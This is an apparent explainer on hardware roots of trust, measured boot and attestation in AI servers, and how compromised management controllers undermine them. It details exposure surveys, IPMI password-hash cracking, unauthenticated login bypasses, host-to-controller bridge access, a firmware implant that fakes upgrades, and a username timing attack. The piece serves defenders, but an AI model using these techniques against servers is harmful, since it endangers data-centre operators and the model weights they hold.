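# Secure boot and hardware roots of trust in AI servers, and what a compromised management controller can undermine

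## How a server establishes what it booted, and where the management controller sits

In secure boot, a computer checks a digital signature on each piece of software before running it, from the first code after power-on to the operating system. This sequence of checks is called a chain of trust. It starts with the root of trust, a component that everybody has to assume works correctly because nothing earlier exists that could check it. The root of trust is usually a little code and a key that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip. Servers that train and run AI models rely on secure boot, as do most laptops and phones.

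A server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC, or simply the controller). Data-centre staff use it to remotely turn the power on or off, watch the screen, change boot settings and install firmware, the software that is stored in chips on the board and runs before any operating system. NVIDIA's DGX H100 systems, AI servers with eight GPUs each, rely on such controllers, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

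Someone who takes over the controller gains all of that. How far they can then undermine the boot checks is less obvious. It depends on which chip holds each key, which code performs each check, and which wires connect the controller to the rest of the board.

### From power-on to the operating system

The host consists of the main processors with their memory and operating system. When power arrives, the processor starts executing code at a fixed location. On a machine with a hardware root of trust, that code sits in read-only memory inside the chip, so an intruder can't replace it, but nobody can patch its bugs either. The code fetches the first block of boot firmware from the SPI flash, a memory chip on the motherboard, and runs that block only if its signature is valid.

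A firmware maker signs each image with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the image and that it hasn't changed since. Supermicro, which builds many AI servers, signs with 4,096-bit RSA keys, according to its *Security Features Descriptions*. A key of that size takes up 512 bytes, and permanent storage inside a processor is scarce, so makers often store only a hash of the public key there. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and with a good one, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a value. Makers burn this hash into one-time-programmable fuses, an arrangement that Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a design guide for device identity, treats as common.

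The full public key ships with the firmware image. The boot code hashes that key and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If an attacker substitutes a different key, the hashes won't match, and if they keep the genuine key but edit the firmware, the signature check will fail.

Older designs lack this anchor. *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, explains that on such machines the initial boot block verifies itself, so the root of trust is just software. Attackers exploited this weakness, and the processor makers responded with Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot, which add manufacturer-supplied code that the processor can validate at boot. However, the server's maker must enable these features. If it didn't, anyone who can write to the SPI flash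 can rewrite the root of trust.

Once the first block has passed, it starts the rest of the boot firmware, which on a modern server follows the UEFI standard. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the boot into six phases. A security phase sets up the bare hardware, a pre-initialisation phase begins UEFI's own signature checks, and a driver phase brings up storage, graphics and network. The firmware then picks a boot device and runs the bootloader from it, and the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel. Firmware performs the checks up to and including the check of the bootloader. The bootloader must then check the kernel, and only some kernels check their drivers.

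Secure Boot, with capitals, is the UEFI version of the idea, and it works from four stores of certificates and hashes:

- db, the allow list, holds certificates and hashes of acceptable boot programs.
- dbx, the deny list, holds those that somebody has revoked.
- The Key Exchange Key store (KEK) determines whose signature can change db and dbx.
- The Platform Key (PK), of which a machine has exactly one, governs changes to KEK. It can also sign changes to db and dbx directly.

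The firmware checks a program against dbx first and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the program runs only if it matches db. The firmware does not use PK or KEK to judge programs. NSA points out that in fast-boot configurations, the firmware may skip these checks for programs that it runs often or that have not changed.

AI servers mostly run Linux, which adds a small program called shim to the boot process. Microsoft signs shim, and nearly all machines have Microsoft's certificates in db. Shim adds its own list of trusted keys, the Machine Owner Keys. Linux distributors sign their kernels with keys on that list, so they don't need Microsoft to sign every release.

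A valid signature identifies a program's signer but does not show that the program is sound. A bootloader with a known flaw keeps its valid signature until someone revokes it using dbx. Deliberately installing such an older version is called a rollback. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader to switch off enforcement from the bootloader onward, while the machine still indicated that Secure Boot was active. Revocation was difficult because, the NSA reports, the hashes of all the vulnerable bootloaders took more room than many devices had for dbx.

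For a management controller, the physical location of the four stores matters more than any of these rules. UEFI keeps them in what Hansen Partnership's *The Meaning of all the UEFI Keys* calls secure variables, which accept an update only if it carries the right signature. Gentoo Wiki's *Secure Boot* warns that anyone who can open an unprotected firmware menu can turn Secure Boot off, and notes that the variables are typically stored in non-volatile memory on the motherboard. On many boards, this memory is a region of the same SPI flash chip that holds the firmware. Firmware code checks the signature on an update when software on the host calls it. A device with its own electrical connection to the flash chip can write to it without going through that check.

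### Measured boot and the PCR

Secure Boot decides locally whether to block a program or let it run, but it cannot prove to a remote party what happened. Measured boot fills that gap by recording what was loaded. Each boot stage hashes the next one before starting it and records the hash (the "measurement") in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a small set of Platform Configuration Registers.

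These registers, PCRs for short, have an unusual property. Software cannot set them. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the single operation available, which software invokes by handing the TPM a register number and a hash:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. The register holds one short value no matter how many measurements go in, and it returns to its starting value only when the platform resets.

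In a toy example, the "hash" of a number is the remainder when its square is divided by 97, so every value fits in two digits. Suppose the measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel are 12, 45 and 78. An attacker then changes the bootloader slightly, and its measurement becomes 46.

| Step | Genuine boot | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | H(0012) = 47 | H(0012) = 47 |
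| Bootloader | H(4745) = 64 | H(4746) = 49 |
| Kernel | H(6478) = 53 | H(4978) = 88 |

The final values differ even though the kernel is identical in both columns, because each new register value depends on the previous one. The order of measurement also matters, since measuring the kernel before the bootloader gives 12.

The altered bootloader can try to restore the genuine PCR value, because it runs before the kernel and can send the TPM any number as the kernel's measurement. In the toy example it succeeds, since trying all hundred possibilities turns up 26, and H(4926) is 53, the genuine value. With a real 256-bit hash, the same search would take about 2^256 tries, and no shortcut is known. Osborn and Challener explain this by assuming that the hash is one-to-one, so that a PCR value stands for one sequence of measurements. Strictly, every hash has collisions because there are more inputs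 than outputs, but the scheme needs only that nobody can find them.

The altered bootloader fails because the previous stage measured it before it ran. No earlier stage measures the first one, so if an attacker can replace the code that makes the first measurement, that code can submit the genuine hashes for every stage, including itself, and then load whatever the attacker wants. The TPM's record would then show a genuine boot that never took place. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, likewise notes that a TPM does not actively collect anything and that another component has to feed it.

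A verifier can learn little from a PCR value alone unless it already has the expected value, so the measuring code also keeps a log of individual measurements. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the chip's specification, describes how the verifier recomputes the PCR value from the log. If the result matches the PCR, the log is accurate and the verifier can judge each entry separately. GNU GRUB, the usual Linux bootloader, logs every command it executes, every file it loads and the options it passes to the kernel.

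A legitimate firmware update changes the PCR, just as an attack does. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a current list of reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

Measured boot records what a server boots but does not block any of it. Under the Trusted Computing Group specification, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. An altered bootloader therefore runs under measured boot and leaves a trace, whereas secure boot would block it without reporting it to anyone outside the server. Measured boot also records the contents of Secure Boot's PK, KEK, db and dbx in PCR 7, so a verifier who checks PCR 7 can detect a change to Secure Boot's keys, though not every verifier does. NSA warns that administrators take disk encryption or TPM attestation as a sign that Secure Boot is on, when both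 can work with it off.

The host's PCRs also may not cover the rest of the machine. The management controller boots its own firmware from its own flash, and the GPUs boot theirs. Unless the server's designers arranged for something to measure those parts, the host's measurements can all be correct while the controller is compromised.

### Device identity and attestation

Anyone can type out a list of good hashes, so the list is useful only if it is signed by a key that provably sits inside the right chip. Attestation consists of this signed report and the check that follows. In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the attester produces evidence about itself, and the verifier compares that evidence with reference values. The verifier also needs endorsements, which are statements in which a manufacturer vouches for the chip. A relying party then acts on the verdict. In one of their examples,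 a company wants to protect a machine-learning model installed on equipment held by other people. The equipment attests, and the company's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts a copy already there, only if the verdict is favourable.

In a TPM the identity starts with the endorsement key, unique to one chip, for which a certificate can vouch. This key usually decrypts and does not sign, so the signing falls to a separate attestation key that the TPM generates, and the two have to be linked. The Trusted Computing Group specification does it with a challenge:

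1. The server sends a certificate authority the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
2. The authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and binds it to the identifier of the attestation key.
3. The TPM recovers the secret only if it holds both keys.
4. The server returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The TPM also restricts what the attestation key can sign. Reports that the TPM generates from its own registers begin with a reserved marker, and it will not use the key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. Software on the host therefore cannot write a false PCR report and have the TPM sign it.

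Many components have no TPM. For them the Trusted Computing Group designed DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which produces identity from very little hardware. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) starts from a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value in the chip that normally only the engine can read. At reset the engine hashes the first code that is about to run, the First Measured Code (FMC), and combines the two into a Compound Device Identifier (CDI):

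CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

HMAC is a keyed hash, and the key here is the UDS. The specification also allows the simpler form H(UDS || H(FMC)). The engine then locks the UDS until the next reset, erases any leftovers from memory and passes the CDI to the code it measured. The function is one-way, so that code cannot recover the UDS from the CDI. Because the code's hash is an input, different code, including malware that replaces the original, receives a different CDI.

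Because a verifier cannot check a secret number directly, Google's profile derives one key pair from the UDS and another from the CDI. The manufacturer certifies the UDS public key in the factory. At each boot, the engine uses the UDS private key to sign a certificate for the CDI public key that includes the measurements, then destroys the UDS private key. Each later layer of software can repeat the procedure with its own CDI in place of the UDS, provided it destroys or locks away that CDI before handing over control. A verifier follows the certificates from the top layer down to the manufacturer.

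The engine does not measure itself, which leaves a gap at the lowest layer. Some manufacturers make the engine updatable, and the Trusted Computing Group specification lists processor and management controller makers as possible examples. An update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a customer has to trust the update process outright.

Signed evidence can also be old. An attacker who recorded a report last month, when the firmware was clean, could send it again today. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable and previously unused number, which the device includes in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the device signed the report after the request, but not when it took the measurements. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, gives the example of a second-stage bootloader, whose measurement changes when somebody updates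 the bootloader, not when a new nonce arrives. Boot attestation also covers only the boot, so an intruder who alters a running kernel three weeks later may leave every PCR unchanged.

The keys in this system differ a good deal in what they prove, and in how much a thief gains.

| Key or secret | What its use proves | What theft would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware maker's signing key | The maker approved this firmware | Signing malicious firmware for every machine with the matching fuses |
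| Private key behind PK or KEK | The signer may change the Secure Boot lists | Adding to db or emptying dbx on every machine with that certificate |
| Private key behind a db certificate | The signer approved this boot program | Signing a malicious bootloader that runs until dbx lists it |
| TPM endorsement key | One particular, genuine TPM is present | Getting certificates for attestation keys that live outside any TPM |
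| TPM attestation key | The PCR values came from that TPM | Signing false PCR values in that server's name |
| DICE device secret (UDS) | The chip is the one the maker certified | Computing the chip's keys for any firmware, past or future |
| CDI for one firmware version | That chip booted that version | Impersonating the chip as it runs that version |

The last two rows show why DICE designers guard the UDS so closely. If a bug leaks a CDI, patching the bug changes the code's hash and gives the chip a new identity, though the thief can keep presenting the old identity until verifiers stop accepting the old version. If the UDS leaks, patching doesn't help, because the thief can hash the new firmware and compute the new CDI.

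The private keys in the first three rows belong to manufacturers and software vendors. The server stores only the matching public keys, so a compromised controller cannot steal the private keys from the board. But if the controller can write to where the list of acceptable keys is stored, it can achieve much the same thing by changing the list.

### The management controller and its connections

*Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 study of these devices, describes the controller as "an always-on server attached to your server." It has its own processor, memory, flash chip, user accounts and operating system (Linux, in most current products). The host's security software does not run on it. The controller draws auxiliary power, so it boots as soon as somebody plugs the server in, and it answers on the network before the host has executed any instructions. It keeps running after the host shuts down,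 until somebody cuts the mains supply.

Some boards give the management controller a dedicated network port, which the operator can attach to a separate management network. On others, the controller shares the host's port and sits behind firewall rules written for the server. Much of the hardware supports both modes, and on several vendors' machines an administrator can switch between them with a command. A network diagram that shows a separate management network may therefore show the intended configuration rather than the actual one.

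Administrators operate the controller through a web page or one of two standard interfaces, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries for IPMI commands from 19 vendors and sorted them by how deeply they reach into the host. The deepest group, with 252 entries, touches processor registers, host memory or the boot firmware. Another 405 change firmware settings, boot order and the like, 381 read the host's state, and 460 cover everyday functions such as console, virtual disks and power. The catalogue spans many products, and no single server offers all of these commands.

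What the controller can physically touch depends on the board.

| Connection | What it carries | How boards differ |
|---|---|---|
| Host firmware flash | Reading and writing boot firmware and settings | Some designs give the controller a direct path, and others put a separate chip in between |
| USB | A virtual keyboard and mouse, and boot media that the controller supplies | An ordinary product feature on most servers |
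| PCIe | Video for the remote console, and on some boards direct access to host memory | Depends on the controller chip and on the host's memory protection |
| I2C and similar low-speed links | Temperatures, power supplies, memory-module data, some processor controls | Moore found a general-purpose I2C command at 17 of 19 vendors |
| Power and reset lines | Turning the host on and off, restarting it | Nearly universal |
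| LPC or eSPI | Commands from host software to the controller | The host usually needs no controller password |

The access described in the PCIe row varies by board and host configuration, so the common claim that "the BMC can read all of memory" is often too broad. HPE's iLO 4 controller has a 16-megabyte window onto host memory, which researchers used in 2019 to read encryption keys from a locked machine. On Supermicro boards, as Moore describes them, the controller must first gain the right to start transfers on the bus, which is harder on the newer generation. The host can still block those transfers with an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach.

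The last row describes access in the opposite direction, from the host to the controller. On controllers that use the open-source OpenBMC software, a program with full privileges on the host can add a controller account or reset a password without logging in. The controller is therefore exposed from two sides, and an attacker who breaks into the host's operating system can go on to compromise the controller, which reinstalling that operating system does not change.

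The controller can use its flash connection to change the firmware covered by the earlier boot checks. On Supermicro's servers, all updates to the host's boot firmware pass through the controller, which checks the signature and a rollback number before writing. This is a sensible defense against an intruder on the host, but it fails if the intruder is on the controller, because the same software checks and writes the update. Supermicro has also had to repair its signature check repeatedly. The remaining protection is whatever the host's own processor verifies at the next power-on. If Boot Guard or its AMD counterpart is active, altered boot code should fail that check. The check does not cover altered settings, because the maker's signature cannot cover values that have to change during normal use. Designs such as Caliptra and Google's Titan chip place the root of trust in silicon that the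 controller's software does not govern.

### What an intruder would want, and three levels of access

An AI server holds two things worth attacking. One is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The weights are stored on disk, pass through host memory and stay in GPU memory while the model runs.

An intruder who can restart the host from their own disk image can read an unencrypted disk. Encryption helps if the TPM releases the disk key only for the expected PCR values, and if those values cover whatever the intruder changed. Reading host memory requires a direct path over PCIe or control of the host's kernel. A management controller's access to host memory does not extend to GPU memory. The more likely route to GPU memory is through the host, whose driver software moves the model weights there, although NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards also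 have their own management controller.

The other asset is the correctness of the computation. An intruder who controls the host kernel could replace the weights with a doctored set or alter results before they leave the server, and users would think the server was working normally. Some management commands in Moore's catalogue change power limits, thermal control and memory throttling on AMD servers, but these mostly reduce speed. Changes to supply voltage are more serious, because a processor running outside its proper voltage range can compute wrong answers from correct code, and signatures and boot measurements don't detect this.

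How much of this an intruder can attempt depends on what "compromised" means, a word that covers at least three situations.

The mildest compromise is a login with a stolen or guessed password. It gives the intruder the functions that the vendor built, which are enough for many purposes: remote keyboard and screen, virtual boot disk, power switch, and firmware update. NVIDIA notes that someone at the remote console can open the host's firmware menu and disable Secure Boot if no password protects the menu. In the products that Moore examined, the firmware's registration tables show that an operator-level account is generally enough to choose the boot device, while updating firmware requires an administrator account. Moore adds that what a device actually enforces may differ from its tables. An intruder with only a login has to work through the vendor's checks, and changing the password may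 be enough to end the intrusion.

An intruder who takes over the controller's operating system can do more. They can run their own programs with full privileges and use every connection on the board directly, bypassing the menus and checks in the vendor's software. They can also falsify what the controller reports, including logs, sensor readings and version numbers. A restart does not reliably remove the intruder. Moore found a controller that restores configuration archives without checking any signature, which let him plant a file that the controller runs with full privileges at every start. This required no change to the firmware, and a reset did not remove the file.

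Replacing the controller's firmware is the deepest level of compromise, and usually the hardest to reach. Moore divides the attack into five steps, which take an intruder from an unauthenticated session to a low-privilege account, an administrator account, full control of the controller's operating system, its firmware, and finally the host. His chained bugs led as far as administrator or full control, and he calls the firmware step tough and the host step tougher. The firmware step is hard partly because a controller can have its own secure boot, with read-only code and fused keys like the host's, and the intruder then needs a flaw in that check or a signing key. An intruder who replaces the firmware gains persistence, because reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disk doesn't change the flash chip that stores the controller's firmware. Upgrading the firmware may not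 help either, because the existing firmware carries out the upgrade and supplies the version number that staff read afterwards.

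## How attackers reach management controllers: a 2026 survey, an exploited flaw and an implant

To do any of this, intruders must first reach the controller, either over the network or from the host it manages. Network access is easier to measure, because anyone can send a packet to an address and see what comes back. Moore did this on a large scale in the summer of 2026 and presented the results that August at two security conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON. He co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks, so alarming numbers are good for his business. But he has published his scanner, OOBscan, so anyone can rerun it.

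### The survey

To survey the public internet, Moore wrote 79 queries for Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Each query targeted one family of device, and he merged the results into a list of 170,869 addresses. OOBscan then tried 63 ports at each address and sent five IPMI commands that don't require a login. 148 rules matched the replies to vendors and products. In all, 126,151 hosts answered.

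More than a fifth of them were probably fake. Defenders and researchers run honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable devices to attract attackers, and Moore used nine rules to spot them. Real controllers had at most 11 open ports, so one rule marked any host with 12 or more as a decoy. Other rules looked for placeholder web pages, or for two vendors' controllers at a single address. The rules flagged 27,796 hosts. OOBscan ran no further tests on these, but Moore left them in the total. Another 83,659 hosts were management controllers, and the rest were mostly serial-console servers, power strips and devices that no rule could identify.

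IPMI worked on 40,634 of the answering hosts. Of these, 24,129 (59.4%) sent the scanner a hash derived from an account's password before any login. The scan also found 7,614 hosts that allowed logins with an empty username and 697 that opened a session with no password.

Moore's slides also contain a second set of counts, with 125,430 hosts, 50,945 of them answering IPMI and 23,288 disclosing a hash. The slides don't explain why the two sets differ. The internet figures here come from the first set, except for one estimate that appears only in the second. TechSpot reported as many as 75,000 internet-facing controllers with the hash weakness, more than the number of hosts that answered IPMI in either of Moore's sets.

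Surveys normally differ somewhat in how many controllers they find. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, points out in a podcast that a scan for Redfish alone finds fewer than one that also tries IPMI and the web login pages. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a separate search by the security company Lava that found 36,872 controllers, 24,650 of which disclosed a password hash. That is close to Moore's figure, although Lava also used Shodan, so the two surveys aren't fully independent.

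Moore ran the same tests on 130,448 devices in corporate inventories, an anonymised sample from runZero's customers. Of these, 72,996 answered IPMI, and 61,817 of those disclosed a hash, about 85%. Moore suspects survivor bias in the internet results, since attackers or owners have presumably already dealt with many of the easiest targets. An outsider can't reach the corporate devices directly, but someone who has broken into one office computer often can.

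Few owners put a controller on the internet deliberately. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that on servers with a shared network port, a controller whose configuration resets can pick up an address on whatever network the port is plugged into. It also mentions exposed machines with a million dollars of GPU hardware. Nobody knows how many exposed controllers are in AI servers, though. Moore could match only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers to the machines they manage.

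### Why IPMI discloses a password hash

The hash disclosure results from the design of IPMI 2.0. Dan Farmer published it in 2013, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2013-4786.

An IPMI login starts with the two sides agreeing on algorithms. The client then sends a random number and a username. The controller looks up that user's password and replies with

HMAC(password, session numbers || random numbers || machine identifier || role || username)

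The client has to prove that it knows the password too, but only after this. That order lets an administrator's software confirm that it has reached the real controller before sending its own proof. But an attacker can stop after the controller's reply. Everything in the formula except the password is public, so the attacker can compute the HMAC for one candidate password after another and compare each result with the controller's. The attacker does this on their own hardware, so the controller records no failed login and nothing triggers an account lockout.

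The design also requires an IPMI controller to store each password in recoverable form, because it needs the password itself to compute the reply. Most systems store only a one-way hash. Lenovo encrypts the stored passwords under a key that is unique to each board. Moore found that Supermicro uses one key for its whole installed base and ships it inside the public firmware.

How useful a disclosed hash is to an attacker depends on the password. Following a California law on default passwords, Supermicro has printed a different password of ten capital letters on each chassis. HPE's labels carry passwords of eight characters, either all digits or a mix of letters and digits.

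| Factory password | Possible values | Time to try them |
|---|---|---|
| HPE, eight digits | 100 million | Seconds on one GPU (Moore) |
| HPE, eight letters and digits | About 1.8 trillion | 32 seconds per hash on eight GPUs (Lava) |
| Supermicro, ten capital letters | About 141 trillion | About an hour on eight GPUs (Lava's estimate) |

Each additional random capital letter makes a password 26 times harder to crack. The last machine in the table would need about 35,000 years to crack sixteen of them, and IPMI 2.0 allows up to twenty characters. The protocol flaw is therefore manageable for an owner who replaces the factory password with a long random one.

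Lava judged that it could recover the passwords behind about a third of the hashes it captured, using public word lists or factory password formats. On 2,340 controllers, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public list. Lava also tested two controllers at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and permits such tests. It recovered both passwords, which were in the factory format. Lava stopped there and reported the exposure, and the provider closed it the same day. Lava also wrote to Supermicro in June, and Supermicro then said it would look at longer passwords, according to Help Net Security.

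Moore recovered factory passwords on 669 of 7,816 HPE iLO 4 controllers but on only one of 4,185 iLO 5 controllers. He searched only the all-digit format completely, so the lower figure may only mean that the newer machines use the other format.

The attacker also needs a valid username, according to NVIDIA, whose security team confirmed that a widely used firmware package still has the 2013 flaw. Some controllers reject invented usernames, so the 59.4% figure may understate how many would disclose a hash to someone who knew a valid one. The username is rarely a secret on Supermicro's servers, because the factory account is still called ADMIN.

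### The firmware audit

Alongside the scan, Moore collected 282 versions of controller firmware from 40 vendors, unpacked them, and had language models read the decompiled code and identify possible flaws. The work used 38 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) in about a month. Of these, 161 million were new output, and the rest came from the models rereading stored context. Half of the tokens went into large-scale measurement and 6% into developing exploits.

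Most of the leads were wrong. Moore tried to refute each one, then tested the remaining ones in emulation or on real hardware, including nine physical servers. He confirmed 123 findings, rated nine of them critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. He also compared eight models on one module of HPE's firmware, using twelve tracked flaws. All eight models found the same six flaws, but two others each appeared in only one model's output. Moore says agreement between models filters out noise, but here it would also have discarded those two real flaws.

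Most of the 123 findings require a login. The more serious exceptions are four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that let an intruder with no credentials become an administrator. The missing checks are quite basic. Some controllers did not check that login messages arrived in the right order, and so compared the client's proof with leftover data instead of a real user's password. When a login request contained an invalid value, OpenBMC fell back on a default key in its own published code instead of refusing the request. Supermicro had added a fixed password to stop the hash disclosure, and intruders could use that password to log in. Several products agreed on encryption at login but then accepted unencrypted commands, because the code checked a marker that the sender writes into each packet instead of what the two sides had agreed.

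Moore uses the 125,430-host set to estimate how many devices an outsider could take over without any credential.

| | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| With flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| With the new findings | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The internet total includes the decoys. If the second set has about as many decoys as the first, the share among real devices is roughly 29%, the same as inside companies. The DEF CON slides give different rates, from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. Moore notes that these include default and weak passwords. That wider definition should raise every rate, but the final internet figure is lower, so something else must differ too. The estimates therefore support only a rough range, from a fifth to a third of devices.

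In August, Network World described the flaws as largely unpatched. Moore omitted part of his DEF CON talk from the published slides "while the vendors catch up on disclosure." In *Lights Out BMC Research*, his company, runZero, names eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC. The company says it will publish technical details as each disclosure process ends, and until then it advises owners to watch the vendors' advisories and isolate their controllers. On 15 September, runZero published the login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC. On 23 September, a runZero researcher, todb (2026), in *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*, described a Lenovo flaw that the same project found but that already had a 2024 CVE number, so some of the audit's findings were already known.

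### CVE-2024-54085, the first controller flaw on CISA's list

Criminals and spies don't necessarily exploit every flaw that researchers can. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first added a management controller flaw to its list of flaws with evidence of real attacks.

The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in MegaRAC, controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium found it and disclosed it in March 2025. MegaRAC's Redfish service used a header in the web request to decide whether to require a login. The sender writes that header, so anyone who could reach the service could forge it and get in without a password. Its severity score is 10.0, the maximum.

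CISA does not publish its evidence. In a podcast, Eclypsium relays an account from Tod Beardsley, who used to work on the list, that outside parties report attacks and CISA lists a flaw only after some verification. Eclypsium's hosts infer that somebody was using the exploit, which is reasonable, but there is little other public evidence. Public information doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, or show how many servers the attackers reached or what they did there, so it is unclear whether anyone used the flaw against AI servers.

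Real attacks on controllers had happened before this. Moore dates the use of an HPE iLO flaw, and the use of IPMI by a ransomware group called JungleSec, to 2017 and 2018. Lava found an exposed iLO 4 login page with a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, though it is unconfirmed whether the attacker had encrypted anything.

### iLOBleed, an implant that faked its own removal

iLOBleed is the best-known case of an attacker staying in a management controller. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, reported in 2021 that it had found the implant in HPE iLO 4 controllers, where it had been present since about 2020. The implant could wipe the host's disks on command, and it survived when the owner reinstalled the operating system.

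A firmware upgrade should have removed iLOBleed, but the attacker now controlled the firmware that handled upgrades. The implant simulated the upgrade and remained installed, so an administrator who followed the correct procedure would have seen an upgrade that apparently worked.

To detect such an implant, someone has to read the flash without relying on the controller's own software, for example by attaching a programming device to the chip. This is feasible for one suspicious server but impractical as a routine check on ten thousand.

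iLO 4 is an old generation, and HPE has since shipped iLO 5 and iLO 6. It's not rare, however. Among the HPE controllers that disclosed an administrator's hash to Moore, more than half were still iLO 4. The servers that carry it are mostly too old for current AI work, so iLOBleed matters here less as a threat to a particular GPU server than as proof that attackers have built this kind of implant and used it.

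### From a rented server up to its controller

Companies that train models often rent whole physical servers. In these bare-metal rentals, the customer has full privileges on the host's operating system, with no layer of the provider's software beneath it. The customer can try to reach the management controller from the host, where a management network offers no protection. If the attempt succeeds, the next customer gets a server with a compromised controller.

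In January 2019, researchers disclosed CVE-2019-6260, nicknamed Pantsdown, a particularly direct route into management controllers. Many vendors build their controllers around ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips, which contain several bridges, circuits through which the host can read and write the controller's memory. The bridges are on by default, and the controller's firmware has to switch them off. If it did not, anyone with full privileges on the host could read or change any of the controller's memory, including its running operating system, and could reach its flash. The controller's log would not record the access, because no login took place.

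In the same year, Eclypsium showed that a customer with this kind of access to a rented server could make firmware changes that remained after the server was returned, a problem it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware, added a controller account and returned the server. When they got the same machine back, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the firmware change. IBM responded by reinstalling the controller firmware on every server between customers.

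Three years after Pantsdown was disclosed, a vendor told Cloudflare (2022) that some of its Quanta machines still had the open bridges. Only some firmware versions included the fix. Cloudflare installed the patched version and found no sign of malicious activity in its logs. According to Moore's DEF CON slides, the newer AST2600 also ships with bridges enabled, and someone can later clear the protective settings.

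Many bare-metal providers now also disable KCS, the host's password-free command channel to the controller. Moore says that leaving it enabled would give customers access to the controller of every server they rent. Cloudflare uses the channel for firmware updates and monitoring, so it restricts which commands host software can send instead of disabling the channel.

The provider's own software can also give customers a route to the controller. Ironic, the part of the open-source cloud system OpenStack that sets up bare-metal servers, needs access to their controllers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports that a user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could include a step that sent arbitrary IPMI commands to that server's controller. One interface restricted such commands to system administrators, but the deployment steps did not. A customer could have exploited this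 even on a server with KCS switched off. OpenStack published corrected versions in July 2026.

Moore lists the components themselves as a third starting point. The controller queries network cards, power supplies and the GPU board over an internal bus that has no authentication. Some of the code that reads the responses uses the lengths supplied by the component without checking them. A counterfeit or second-hand part could exploit this.

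### Defences and the routes they close

The usual first defense is a separate management network, often a VLAN, which is a partition that network switches enforce on shared cabling. Other defenses each address a single route to the controller.

| Way in | Defence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Password hash over IPMI | Turn IPMI off, or set a long random password and an unusual username on every controller | Logins through the web page and Redfish |
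| Flaws that need no login | Separate management network, prompt firmware updates | Attacks from a machine already on that network |
| Accidental exposure through a shared port | Dedicated management port | Wrong cabling or switch settings |
| Commands from the host | Switch off KCS and the chip's bridges | Provisioning software with its own access |
| Firmware left by an earlier customer | Reinstall the controller's firmware between customers | An implant that fakes the installation |

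Moore's first recommendation is to turn IPMI off and use Redfish instead, which removes the hash disclosure and most of the flaws in his audit. Owners who switch still have to restrict who can connect to Redfish. It was reachable on 84,765 of the internet hosts, twice as many as IPMI, and CVE-2024-54085 was a Redfish flaw. Moore also found new Redfish flaws, including one that can be exploited without logging in.

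When a whole data centre shares one management network, every controller on it can reach every other, so one compromised controller can attack the rest without crossing a firewall. Moore therefore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where the equipment allows it. Cloudflare makes its management network accessible only within each data centre, and staff enter it through an intermediate machine that authenticates them. It also disables the controllers' default accounts and logs every login, firmware update and power command.

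The US government has recommended much of this for years. In June 2023, NSA and CISA advised owners to isolate controllers on their own VLAN, protect their credentials, update their firmware routinely and monitor its integrity. That month, CISA also ordered federal civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the public internet, or put them behind separate access controls, within 14 days of discovering them. The order does not bind private companies, including those that rent out GPU servers.

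## From controller to host: NVIDIA's test that switched off Secure Boot

An intruder who has taken over a management controller still has to reach the host to copy model weights or tamper with a computation. NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks the company's hardware to find flaws before others do, tried to do this from a controller running AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Tereshkin and Zabrocki (2023) presented the attack in *Breaking BMC* at DEF CON that August, and NVIDIA published its own account in June 2025.

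Without source code, the team reverse-engineered a firmware image, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them. In the talk, the team combined about a dozen bugs into one attack on a controller with IPMI enabled, and the attack ended with an implant in the host's SPI flash.

### Breaking into the controller

The controller returned a password hash over IPMI, but only to someone who supplied a valid username. The team found usernames by timing the replies. The firmware compared the submitted name with the stored one and stopped at the first difference, so a name with more correct initial letters took slightly longer to reject. Confirming one letter at a time reduces the search for an eight-letter lowercase name from about 209 billion candidates to at most 208, plus repeats to average out timing noise.

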